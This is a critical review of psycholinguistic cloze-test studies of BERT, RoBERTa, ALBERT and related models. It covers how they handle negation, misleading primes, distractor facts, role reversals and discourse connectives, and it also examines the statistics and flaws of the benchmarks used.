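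Adding "not" left BERT-large's first choice unchanged in 31.3% of the commonsense sentences, 41.9% of a set made from quiz-like questions, and 54.2% of one large group of encyclopedic facts. Its rankings of the whole vocabulary also stayed very similar, with a correlation of .89 for the commonsense sentences. Any two sentences of the same form might have similar rankings, so Kassner and Schütze also compared sentences with different answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. In all but two of the sets, the rankings for these sentences were significantly less similar than the rankings with and without "not".

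BERT-large changes its first choice in more than two thirds of the commonsense pairs, so Kassner and Schütze's conclusion that the models do not distinguish positive from negative sentences is too strong for that model. A repeated answer is also not always an error, because if BERT names the wrong birthplace for someone, the same city makes the negated sentence true. However, some repeated answers are plainly wrong. BERT-large completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gives it a slightly higher probability after "cannot". The response to "Lexus is not owned by" is better, since the first choice changes from "Toyota" to "Ferrari".

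To test whether the training method could teach negation, Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT-base from scratch on an artificial language. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives, with as many sentences like "x is good" as sentences like "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, the model saw only the positive or only the negative sentences in training and was tested on the others. It completed 90% of the training sentences correctly and 20% of the new ones. When the researchers instead trained BERT to label sentences as true or false, it got 100% of the new ones right. The network can therefore learn what "not" does, at least in a tiny language, but it did not learn this from filling in blanks, even when negative sentences were as common as positive ones.

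### Does the test measure missing context?

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object to testing negation with sentences that have no context. "Birds cannot fly" is a reasonable thing to say while looking at ostriches, or as a wrong option in a multiple-choice exam. People who read it on its own imagine something like a biology lesson and judge it false, but a model has no reason to assume that setting. If it completes "Birds cannot" with "fly", the cause may be the missing context rather than a failure to process the "not".

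The objection is a good one for "A robin is not a". BERT is trained to predict what people write, and hardly anybody would write either of the two endings the test compares. "Tree" makes the sentence true but pointless. Whether the objection explains the scores depends on how models perform when they are given a context.

Gubelmann and Handschuh ruled out an answer in the sentence before the blank: "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___." Any activity except drawing is acceptable. They made the test harder by choosing the excluded verb from the model's predictions for "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___". They also wrote versions in which the person tries to do the activity as often as possible, so that repeating the verb is acceptable.

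Their best model, a RoBERTa-large they had trained further on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb in about 8% of the negative versions and 52% of the positive ones. When the forbidden verb was a model's own first choice for that person, the error rate was almost 14% for this RoBERTa-large and almost 40% for a BERT-large with the same further training. Gubelmann and Handschuh conclude that nearly all the models they tested are sensitive to negation, and that the best one understands it.

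Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of the experiment and found that the positive and negative versions differ in more than negation, since one has "tries to draw as often as possible" and the other "doesn't like to draw". Other small words also had a large effect. BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb 96.3% of the time when the second sentence was "She does really like to ___", but only 3.3% of the time without "does" and "really". In the easier version, the model often failed to repeat the verb even when the first sentence was positive, so avoiding the verb after "doesn't" is weak evidence that it understood the negation.

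Kletz and colleagues therefore wrote sentence pairs that differ only in negation, starting from sentences like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." For each model, they kept only the combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model's top prediction repeated the verb. They then changed the sentences in four ways and counted how often the top prediction changed.

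| Change to the sentences | Should the answer change? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She isn't happy to" | yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| "who doesn't like to" | yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| Both of these | no | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "She is very happy to" | no | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

The "very" row shows that adding "very" to the second sentence changes BERT-large's answer nearly as often as adding "not", so its 44.7% is not good evidence that it understands negation. BERT-base responds more to "very" than to "not", and repeats the forbidden verb in more than 96% of the negative sentences.

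RoBERTa-large does much better. It also passed a check in which the second sentence was about somebody else. If Joyce doesn't like to smoke, Janet still might, and RoBERTa-large's answers changed much less often in these cases than when both sentences named the same person. Kletz and colleagues conclude that it has some grasp of "not". However, it still gives the verb that "not" rules out in 17% to 35% of the negative sentences. With two negations, repeating the verb would be natural, but the model's answer still changes 43.5% of the time.

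These results support the pragmatic objection for RoBERTa-large, which can use "not" when the context makes clear what the word rules out. BERT-base failed to use the negation even with that context, so missing context can't be the whole reason for its 0% on the robin sentences.

### Further training on negation

Several groups have tried to fix the problem with further training. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, suggest that ordinary training seldom shows a model how adding or removing "not" affects whether a text makes sense, so they designed two additional tasks. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "The weather report showed sunny skies" and predicts whether the next sentence contains a negation. In the other, it has to tell the real next sentence from a copy with the negation added or removed. Matching topics doesn't help with this second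 task, as it does in BERT's original next-sentence task, because both candidates have the same topic.

They measured the effect on CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages that contain negations. With the second task, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.9%. CondaQA also has edited versions of each passage, some with a different meaning. The share of questions that BERT-large answered correctly for every version rose from 3.6% to 11.1%.

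In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) extended the first task from three words ("not", "n't" and "never") to 214 expressions, including "unable" and "no longer". Training on words with negative prefixes or suffixes helped most on CondaQA. As a control, they gave the models the same amount of ordinary next-sentence training on passages without negation.

| CondaQA accuracy | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
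|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.8% | 54.1% |
| Ordinary next-sentence training | 46.0% | 63.9% |
| Predicting negation, with prefixes and suffixes | 50.1% | 68.0% |

Tan and Blanco say that the control rules out a general benefit of more training, which is true for BERT-large. But the ordinary training accounted for 9.8 points of RoBERTa-large's 13.9-point gain on CondaQA, so most of that gain may have little to do with negation. On a second set of negated questions, the ordinary training lowered both models' scores, which fits Tan and Blanco's conclusion better.

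All these models are also trained on CondaQA questions before being tested on it, so their scores don't show how they would now fill the blank after "A robin is not a". Kassner and Schütze's experiment with an artificial language gives reason for caution, because their BERT learned to classify negated sentences perfectly after failing to complete them.

Work on left-to-right models suggests another reason a model's answer might fail to reflect "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are far larger than BERT. Both contain components that process negation correctly, but attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts that often make the answer wrong. Disabling those late attention components greatly improved accuracy. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) adds that some attention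 heads that support the original answer support it less when the question contains a negation. BERT may not work the same way, but the fact that it ranks "bird" first doesn't prove that "not" had no effect inside the network.

### Words that should make no difference

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether an irrelevant word could change a correct answer. They took facts that BERT-large had completed correctly and put a misprime, a wrong word followed by a question mark, before each one. For "Munich is located in ___", the misprime could be a random word ("Dinosaurs?"), the answer to a similar question ("Somalia?"), or a wrong word that BERT-large had ranked high ("Prussia?"). In a fourth version, they put 20 short sentences such as "Good to know" between the high-ranked word and the fact. The table gives the share of correct answers that BERT-large lost.

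| Misprime | Commonsense facts (146) | Birthplaces (386) | Wikidata facts with one answer (7,034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 52.1% | 11.7% | 22.1% |
| Answer to a similar question | 59.6% | 44.7% | 48.3% |
| Wrong word that the model ranked high | 82.9% | 99.5% | 59.9% |
| The same, 20 sentences earlier | 70.6% | 98.4% | 41.2% |

A misleading word causes the most errors when it is a plausible answer, and placing it farther from the blank only partly reduces them. After "Cicero?", BERT-large completes "Platonism is named after" with "Cicero". Kassner and Schütze take this as a sign that BERT matches the current text against similar text instead of recalling facts. Some correct answers don't change. After "Secular?", the model still fills in "religious" as the kind of text the Quran is.

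They assume that people would ignore the misprimes, which seems right for Cicero but less clear for "Talk? Birds can ___", which a reader could take as a short exchange about parrots. The format is also unusual, and BERT-large lost half of its correct commonsense answers even when the added words were random. Part of the loss could therefore come from the strange input, as with Ettinger's shuffled sentences.

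In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) controlled for this by always adding a word. They compared the effect of a related word with that of an unrelated one. For instance, they put "airplane" or "table" before "I wanted to become a ___" and measured the probability of "pilot". The word pairs came from experiments on semantic priming, in which people respond faster to a word after a related one. They took the ratio of the two probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did for role reversals. They tested 2,112 sets of words, each in ten contexts that narrowed the choice to different degrees and one that gave no information.

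Related words helped BERT most when the sentence gave little information about the missing word, and helped less as the sentence became more informative. People show a similar pattern.

In very informative sentences, the related word often lowered the probability of the target. After "meteorite", BERT-large completes "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" with "bacon" (probability .78). After "pork", "bacon" is less than a sixteenth as probable and no longer among the top five words. The most probable word is "eggs", which is already in the sentence. If BERT simply added up associations, "pork" should have made "bacon" more probable, so an irrelevant word can evidently mislead the model in less predictable ways too.

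### Facts about Sebastian

In the misprime tests, the correct answer comes from what BERT learned in training. Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, used facts that a model can get only from the input text: "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ___." They tested eight models, including both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, and chose items on which every model gave "Paris" a higher probability than the other capitals in the set.

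A model could pass this test by linking "France" and "capital", without keeping track of where Sebastian lives. Pandia and Ettinger therefore added distractors, as in "Sebastian lives in France, and Rowan lives in Indonesia." In other versions, Sebastian has visited Indonesia. The sentences are ordinary English and state the relevant fact outright, so neither strange formatting nor missing context can explain a failure. The full set has 40,928 sentences, including similar items about jobs, monuments and sports.

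Adding one related distractor made the models choose the right answer much less often. A second and third had little further effect, and some models recovered slightly. Unrelated additions, such as "Rowan drives a car", had a small effect that grew gradually with their number. The related distractors therefore hurt performance by adding a country or capital that competed with the right one, not just by making the sentence longer.

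The order of the facts also mattered. When the question was about Rowan, whom the text mentions last, the sharp drop after one distractor disappeared in every model except the smallest GPT-2. A program that always answered with the last country mentioned would show the same difference, since it would be right about Rowan and wrong about Sebastian. Pandia and Ettinger infer that the models rely heavily on similarity of meaning and word position, rather than on a stable record of who lives where.

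RoBERTa-large was the most resistant to distractors, just as it was the best at handling "not", but its accuracy still fell. Pandia and Ettinger suggest that its larger training set helps, but they can't tell whether it represents the facts better or uses shortcuts that their test doesn't catch. They also point out that similar but irrelevant words interfere with human reading. Their experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how much more distractors affect the models than people. *Lost in the Noise* found in January 2026 that much newer language models also make mistakes when irrelevant material surrounds a question.

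## The same tests on more models and with more sentences

Ettinger tested two sizes of one model. She acknowledges that her test sets are small, and none has more than 88 different contexts. Anna Rumshisky's group at the University of Massachusetts Lowell later ran the same sentences on many more models, then built much larger sets in the same style.

### Eighteen out of 34

BERT's top-5 accuracy of 52.9% on CPRAG-102 means 18 successes in 34 contexts. Suppose those contexts were a random sample of all the passages somebody could write in this style. The range of long-run accuracies that fit the result reasonably well is then

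$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of successes, $n$ is the number of contexts, and $z$ is 1.96 for the usual 95% range. With $\hat{p} = .529$ and $n = 34$, this gives roughly 37% to 69%. BERT might succeed on little more than a third of such passages, or on more than two thirds. To halve the width of that range, a researcher would need about four times as many contexts.

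The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the contexts are not independent. *psycholinguistic eval*, a web page that reproduces Ettinger's sets, lists all 34 with their three endings, and the same words recur. "Monopoly" is the expected ending in a passage about Park Place, an unexpected ending from the right category in one about checkmate, and an unexpected ending from a different category in one about a touchdown. Four contexts are about games and sports, four about garden and workshop tools, and four about things worn below the waist. A model that is good at predicting words for tools therefore does better on several items at once.

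### RoBERTa and ALBERT do much better

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested 29 models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and T5, a Google model that reads a text with gaps and writes the missing pieces. The table shows how often the expected word was among a model's first five predictions. The counts and ranges were calculated from the percentages.

| Model | CPRAG-102 | 95% range | ROLE-88 |
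|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 52.9% (18 of 34) | 37–69% | 37.5% |
| T5-xl | 58.8% (20) | 42–74% | 44.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.4% (28) | 66–92% | 55.7% |
| ALBERT-v2-xxlarge | 85.3% (29) | 70–94% | 50.0% |

The ranges for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large overlap slightly, but both models were tested on the same contexts, so it is better to compare them only where one succeeded and the other failed. RoBERTa-large got 10 more contexts right overall. At one extreme, it got everything right that BERT-large did, plus those 10, for a split of 10 to 0. At the other, it got all 16 of BERT-large's misses right but failed on 6 that BERT-large had solved. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would come up about once in 500 tries in the first case and once in 20 in the second, so the improvement is probably real. The difference of one context between RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-v2-xxlarge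 is too small to show that either is better.

BERT's low score on the lipstick set is therefore not a general limit of training on masked words, since RoBERTa learned in much the same way, from more text. The top-5 scores don't show how the better models succeed. They might connect the man's request to his complaint, or have stronger associations between kisses, red marks and lipstick. Running Ettinger's shuffled and shortened contexts on RoBERTa-large would help to distinguish these explanations.

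It is also unclear why these two models are better. Zhao (2022), in slides also titled *Life after BERT*, concludes that a model's size, architecture, training objective and amount of training text don't predict its linguistic abilities. Some comparisons support this. RoBERTa-large has about as many parameters as BERT-large but trained on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes against 16), which would be a natural explanation if ALBERT-xxlarge hadn't matched it with BERT's 16 gigabytes and only 235 million parameters. T5-xl has 2.8 billion parameters and 750 gigabytes of text, and does worse than both. (ALBERT reuses the same parameters in every layer, so its parameter count understates how much computation it does.)

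But Zhao's conclusion rests largely on a different benchmark, made of template questions, and it is too strong for role reversal. Size is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing T5 with ALBERT, but within each family the larger model is better. T5's accuracy on ROLE-88 rises from 9.1% in the smallest version to 27.3%, 36.4% and 44.3% in the larger ones. Across the four sizes of ALBERT-v2, accuracy rises from 26.1% to 50.0% and never drops from one size to the next.

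### What the final period does

BERT's top-5 accuracy on CPRAG-102 fell from 52.9% to 3% (one context out of 34) when Lialin and colleagues left out the period that Ettinger had put after each blank.

Ettinger's worry that BERT might start a longer phrase can hardly explain a collapse this large. A more likely cause is that almost every sentence in BERT's training text ends in a punctuation mark, so when the blank comes last in the input, a punctuation mark is the best guess. A person who sees "stop wearing that ___" assumes the experimenter wants a word. BERT has no instructions to supply one, so a period after the blank has to serve that purpose.

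Adding or removing the period doesn't change what BERT has learned about lipstick. A score near zero can therefore result from the format of the question, and reading it as missing knowledge before trying another format would be a mistake. The effect also complicates comparisons with left-to-right models such as GPT-2, which can't use a period that comes after the blank.

### A preference score that does not fit

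RoBERTa-large's result on CPRAG-102 is also hard to believe. Its preference accuracy is 29.4%, or 10 of 34 contexts, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three words.

Yet RoBERTa-large had the expected word among its top five in 28 contexts. Any word ranked above a top-five word must also be in the top five, so in at least 18 contexts a rival such as "mascara" or "bracelet" would have to be there too, ahead of the expected word. BERT-large, which does much worse on the top-five measure, ranks the expected word above its rivals in 27 contexts.

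The preference scores also differ by vocabulary, with only the models that use BERT's vocabulary doing better than guessing. Understanding kisses or touchdowns shouldn't depend on a model's vocabulary, so the cause may be how the scoring program looked up the words. RoBERTa's vocabulary has one entry for a word that follows a space and another for the same letters without the space. A program that looks up "football" without the space gets the probability of the wrong entry. Alternatively, RoBERTa's vocabulary may split some of the words into several pieces, since Ettinger only made sure that they were single entries in BERT's. Because the set reuses the same words, a few bad lookups would distort the scores on many items.

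No published correction or comment seems to confirm either explanation, so a fault is only suspected. Still, the 29.4% can't be used as evidence that RoBERTa-large confuses lipstick with mascara. The top-5 scores are more reliable, because a lookup error could easily make a program miss correct answers but is unlikely to produce 28 of them.

### Sensible answers that count as wrong

Lialin and colleagues also examined T5-xl's answers. They found them plausible in 79.4% of the 34 contexts, though they matched the expected word in only 58.8%. In about seven contexts, then, a reasonable completion was marked wrong.

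Some passages have more than one good answer. In one, Eleanor offers her visitor coffee and then realizes that she doesn't have a clean ___. The expected word is "cup", but "mug" is just as good. In another, Keith gets hotter all afternoon and finally puts on a pair of ___. The expected word is "shorts", but "sunglasses" would also work. Other passages allow almost no choice. After the remark about an animal like Eeyore, the child has to be pretending to be a donkey.

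Plausibility is a looser standard than a match, and somebody has to judge it. T5-xl's 79.4% also can't be compared directly with BERT's 52.9%, which would rise too if someone judged BERT's misses the same way. It probably wouldn't rise as much, given misses such as the newspaper for the snowed-in family. People also agree strongly on the completions in this set, which limits the number of good alternatives. They agree far less on the role-reversal sentences, so counting good alternatives as misses is a much more serious problem there.

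### Fifteen hundred sentences from GPT-3

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, set out to replace the small sets with larger ones. For role reversal, they gave GPT-3, a large left-to-right model from OpenAI, a few example pairs and asked it to write more. GPT-3 produced about 4,700 sentences. The researchers removed 68% of these by hand, mostly duplicates and sentences with no partner, but also some that made no sense ("The camper reported which book the girl had eaten"). The remaining 750 pairs form ROLE-1500.

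The researchers enlarged the simple negation set by filling a template, "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree", with nouns and categories from published lists, which gave 770 pairs. They also used GPT-3 to write pairs, and kept another 750 after rejecting seven eighths of its output. They then ran 22 models on all the data. As in Ettinger's study, they computed top-5 accuracy on the negation sets only for the sentences without "not". Those scores therefore measure whether a model knows that a robin is a bird, and the drops in the last three columns are unrelated to negation.

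| Expected word among the first five | ROLE-88 | ROLE-1500 | Categories, original | Categories, template | Categories, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 37.5% | 21.5% | 100% | 65.1% | 53.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7% | 26.1% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 53.7% |
| ALBERT-v2-xxlarge | 50.0% | 29.0% | 100% | 42.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-3 | 44.4% | 24.6% | 94.4% | 65.9% | 63.3% |

Chance alone can't explain these drops. BERT-large's 33 successes in 88 sentences are consistent with a long-run accuracy between about 28% and 48%, and 21.5% is well below that range. Even with only 18 original nouns, its perfect score is consistent only with a long-run accuracy of about 82% or higher. Either the new sentences must be harder for the models, or the new answers must be harder to match.

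The rules for the GPT-3 set partly explain the result for the categories. They accept either "bird" or "animal" as the target for "A robin is", but only the word used in the original sentence then counts as correct. Two human annotators, who presumably knew the categories, matched the target 45.5% of the time when they completed 100 of these sentences, and 58.5% of the time on the template sentences.

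### A "right" verb that people seldom give

A deeper problem with the role-reversal set ROLE-1500 is that GPT-3 generated the verbs chosen as correct, and nobody collected human answers first. In ROLE-88, the correct verb is the one people gave most often.

GPT-3 was imitating sentences like "The doctor treated which patient the nurse had examined", which appears in the example prompt that Shivagunde and colleagues print. The nurse might equally have called, admitted, washed or comforted the patient. The sentence also isn't ordinary English, because "treat" can't be followed by a "which patient" clause the way "forget" can.

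The human check confirms that the verbs are close to arbitrary. The two annotators gave the target verb in 10% of 100 sentences. Their agreement with each other was .07, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, compared with .50 and .45 for the two category sets.

BERT-large ranks the target verb first in 9.1% of the sentences, about as often as people give it (10%). The two xxlarge versions of ALBERT do so slightly more often, in 12.2% and 11.6%. The human figure comes from only 100 sentences, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, and the data don't support ranking people above or below these models. On ROLE-88, BERT-large's first choice was clearly less like people's answers than another person's would be. BERT-large scores lower on ROLE-1500 than on ROLE-88, but the gap between it and people has disappeared.

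This also changes the meaning of what Shivagunde and colleagues regard as their most striking result, that GPT-3 could write the sentences but "solve" only 24.6% of them. When GPT-3 wrote "examined", it picked one of many verbs that would fit. Asked later to complete the same sentence, it may pick another, as might a human author who had forgotten the first choice. The 24.6% therefore measures how predictable GPT-3's verbs are rather than whether it knows what nurses do to patients.

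The comparison between models is less affected, since all of them must predict the same arbitrary verbs. ALBERT-v2-xxlarge overtakes RoBERTa-large on ROLE-1500, and larger models again do better than smaller ones within every family. A model that ignored the roles could still guess some verbs from the nouns, though, and top-5 accuracy doesn't show whether it did. Ettinger tested for this by comparing a model's preference for the same verb in both noun orders, but the larger study doesn't include that test.

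### What statistical power adds

The main argument for the larger sets is statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference between two models if one exists. Shivagunde and colleagues estimated this power for the two best models on each set.

| Set | Power |
|---|---|
| ROLE-88 | .26 |
| ROLE-1500 | .72 |
| Negation, original | .01 |
| Negation, template | .04 |
| Negation, GPT-3 | 1.00 |

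A test with a power of .26 would miss the difference between the two best models about three times out of four, which is a good reason not to rank RoBERTa-large above ALBERT based on ROLE-88.

Power depends on the number of sentences and on how far apart the two models are. Several models get all 18 original category sentences right, so there is no gap between them to detect. In the template set, the two best models, GPT-3 (65.9%) and BERT-large (65.1%), are so close that even 770 sentences are too few to separate them. These sets may still be useful for other comparisons, despite the very low power figures. For example, 18 sentences are enough to distinguish a model that gets all of them right from one that gets none.

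A set of 1,500 sentences can measure very precisely how often a model agrees with GPT-3's choice of verb, but high statistical power does not make that choice correct.

Some of the published numbers also look like errors. All four sizes of GPT-2 score exactly 0% on ROLE-88 and on the original categories, but between 11% and 19% on ROLE-1500 and between 38% and 64% on the larger category sets. A model that finds the category for half of 750 nouns would not miss it for all 18 of the original nouns. The reported average gain of left-to-right models on the larger sets comes from these zeros. Neither size of RoBERTa ever ranks the target verb first in the 1,500 sentences of ROLE-1500, although the verb is among their top five about a quarter of the time. T5-xl has identical accuracies on the template and GPT-3 category sets at every cutoff, so somebody probably copied one row into the wrong table.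 These problems don't affect the results for BERT, but they make comparisons between families of models risky.

### A changed answer is not a corrected one

For the sentences with "not", Shivagunde and colleagues measured what they call sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the model's first choice changes when "not" is added. BERT-base changed its first choice in 16.7% of the original pairs, 53.5% of the template pairs and 35.9% of the GPT-3 pairs. For BERT-large, the figures are 33.3%, 53.5% and 40.3%. The researchers infer that earlier findings of insensitivity to negation may have come from the small test sets.

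That doesn't follow, because Ettinger's 0% is a preference accuracy, which compares only the true ending with the false one. When "not" is added to the robin sentence, BERT-large's first choice changes from "bird" to "robin". The change rate counts this pair as a success, even though the new sentence is false. Ettinger's measure counts it as a failure, because the false ending "bird" is still more probable than the true ending "tree".

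The change rate can also miss an effect of "not". BERT-large ranks "daisy" first for both "A daisy is a" and "A daisy is not a", which counts as no effect. The result would be the same even if, among the lower-ranked words, "not" had moved a true category far above a false one. In principle, a model could have a change rate of 100% and a preference accuracy of 0%, or the reverse, on the same sentences.

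For Ettinger's less natural sentences, such as those on vitamins not being very bad, Zhao reports both how often models prefer the true ending and how often negation changes their predictions. RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge each prefer the true ending in only one of the eight negative contexts, although RoBERTa changes its predictions after negation in 33% of cases and ALBERT in only 5%. T5-xl is right in four of the eight negative contexts but only three of the eight affirmative ones, which is about what guessing would produce.

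The change rate could also be higher on the new sentences because the models' top two words are almost equally probable, so any added word can swap their order. Kletz and colleagues checked for this by adding "very", which changed BERT-large's first choice nearly as often as "not" did. The larger negation sets have no such control. GPT-3's first choice changed in 100% of the pairs in all three sets, but without a control or a check of the new answers, this doesn't show that it used "not" correctly.

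### Newer models

Published scores on these sets appear to stop with GPT-3. No study seems to have run these tests on current large left-to-right models, on ModernBERT, a masked model from 2024, or on masked diffusion models, which write text by filling many blanks over repeated passes. The scores above describe models from 2018 to 2022, so it would be wrong to assume that the models people use now share BERT's failures, or even RoBERTa's.

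Rerunning the tests would be easy, but a high score would be hard to interpret. Ettinger's sentences have been public for years, and *psycholinguistic eval* prints each context of the lipstick set next to its expected word, so the recent web text used to train a model may include the answers. A fair test of a current model would need new passages in the same style, with answers from enough people to show how many good completions each blank has.

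## Tests of pragmatic inference: connectives and implied meaning

In Ettinger's lipstick item, no word states how the man's request relates to his complaint, so the reader has to infer it. Writers often state such connections with a word like "so", "however" or "before". To restore that word when a researcher hides it, a model has to work out how the two events are related. In "Ann studied all week. ___, she failed the exam", the missing word could be "however", because people who study usually pass. If she had passed, "therefore" would fit better. "Before" and "after" give the order of two events. "And" literally means only that both happened, although people often assume they happened in the order mentioned.

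Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, built five cloze tests around these words, which linguists call discourse connectives. They tested two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa and four of ALBERT, without further training. They left out left-to-right models because the words that determine the connective often come after the blank.

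### Connectives in newspaper articles

Pandia and colleagues began with 17,476 passages from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles labeled to show how neighboring clauses and sentences are related. They hid one connective in each passage and counted a model as right if it gave the original word the highest probability among 66 single-word connectives.

| Original connective ranks first | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
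|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 51% | 66% | 57% |
| Conjunction ("and", "also") | 74% | 79% | 59% |
| Order in time ("after", "when") | 50% | 71% | 66% |
| Concession ("but", "however") | 25% | 51% | 46% |
| Result ("so", "therefore") | 24% | 34% | 29% |

Random guessing would give about 1.5%, so all three models do well overall. But BERT-large is three times as accurate on conjunctions as on results, perhaps because it tends to default to "and", its first choice in 46% of its errors. The share is 34% for RoBERTa-large and 5% for ALBERT-xxlarge, whose errors are more varied. "And" can join almost any two clauses, so a model that chooses it by default will often be right on conjunctions without identifying how the events are related.

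For the same reason, many of these errors may not be misunderstandings. "It rained, and they canceled the match" describes the same cause and effect as "It rained, so they canceled the match", but a model that chooses "and" gets no credit if the journalist wrote "so". Pandia and colleagues point out that people would also struggle to guess many of the original words, and they report no human scores. BERT-large's 24% therefore doesn't show how often the model missed a causal link.

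### Glasses or shoes

Newspaper passages also contain clues from grammar and vocabulary that have little to do with pragmatics. To remove most of these clues, Pandia and colleagues adapted 30 pairs of short stories from a 2014 experiment on human readers. In one pair, Mr. Brown wants to look for glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. In the last sentence, which begins with the blank, he heads for an optician in one version and a shoe store in the other. The story leads us to expect the optician, so "therefore" and "so" are right in that version, while "however", "instead" and "nevertheless" are right for the shoe store. The two versions are otherwise almost identical, and the researchers checked only which of these five words was most probable.

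| Model | Concessive version ("however") | Causal version ("therefore") | Pairs with both right | Pairs with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73% | 27% | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 60% | 43% | 1 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 40% | 46% | 0 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43% | 67% | 3 | 0 |
| ALBERT-base | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| ALBERT-large | 60% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 53% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
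| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57% | 70% | 9 | 1 |

ALBERT-base gets 90% of the concessive versions right but only 10% of the causal ones, because it chooses a word like "however" nearly every time. It never switches between concessive and causal words within a pair, so it gets exactly one version of each pair right and its pair accuracy is 0%. BERT-base also chooses the same kind of word in both versions of every pair, though which kind it chooses varies from story to story.

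Pandia and colleagues don't report how often a model got both versions wrong, but it follows from their other numbers. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies on the two versions, $p$ the share of pairs with both right, and $q$ the share with both wrong. Every remaining pair contributes one right answer, so

$$a_1 + a_2 = 2p + (1 - p - q) = 1 + p - q$$

and therefore $q = 1 + p - a_1 - a_2$. This matters for ALBERT-xxlarge, whose pair accuracy of 30% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A guesser would get both versions wrong about as often as both right, whereas ALBERT-xxlarge got 9 pairs right and only 1 wrong. If the direction of its changes were random, a split at least that favorable would occur about 1% of the time. It is the best of eight models, so some luck is possible, but it probably does make some use of the difference between the optician and the shoe store. BERT-large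 changed its kind of answer in only one pair, which is good evidence that it mostly ignores the difference.

### When "and" suggests "and then"

"Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth" sounds odd because it suggests that she brushed them in bed. The order of events is an implicature, something a speaker suggests without literally saying it. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction ("Some people have pets. In fact, all people do") or reinforce it by stating it outright.

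Pandia and colleagues wrote 160 pairs of sentences to test whether models pick up this implicature. In one pair, Maggie did the paperwork by hand "and" the company bought new computers. The sentence continues with either "which is to say" or "in fact", then repeats the two events with a blank between them. The researchers expect "before" in the first case, which reinforces the suggested order, and "after" in the second, which cancels it. To pass, a model only has to give the expected word a higher probability than the other.

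| Model | "In fact" ("after" expected) | "Which is to say" ("before" expected) | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24% | 79% | 4% | about 1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 69% | 49% | 18% | about 0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 61% | 21% | 4% | about 22% |
| ALBERT-large | 83% | 37% | 20% | about 0% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 6% | 98% | 4% | about 0% |

The highest score is ALBERT-large's 20%. Most failures again occur because a model gives the same answer whatever the phrase, as ALBERT-xlarge does with "before". The phrases do change some models' answers, almost always in the expected direction for RoBERTa-base and ALBERT-large, but usually in the opposite direction for RoBERTa-large.

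The expected answers are also open to doubt. Nobody asked people to complete these sentences, so the standard comes from linguistic theory and from experiments on related sentences. "In fact" often introduces a stronger claim. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, give the example of a speaker who says that Jo had some of a cake and then adds that Jo in fact finished it, which cancels the suggestion that Jo left some. With "and", both "before" and "after" make the claim stronger, because each adds an order that the literal meaning lacks. A speaker could reasonably use "in fact" to insist that Maggie did the paperwork by hand before the computers came. Event knowledge also favors "before", since new computers usually put an end to paperwork by hand, so a model that relies on this knowledge could fail the "in fact" version.

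Another test replaced "and" with "and then" in the same sentences, giving 320 comparisons. After "in fact", the word "after" should become less probable, because it now contradicts the first half of the sentence. After "which is to say", "before" should become less probable, because it now repeats the first half. Guessing would give 50%, but the models were right in at most 7% of cases, apart from RoBERTa-large's 21% on the repetitions. Scores this far below 50% mean that adding "then" nearly always made the target word more probable, possibly because "then", "before" and "after" are all words about time. The repetitions are weak evidence of a failure, since "which is to say" normally introduces a restatement, but the contradictions are stronger evidence.

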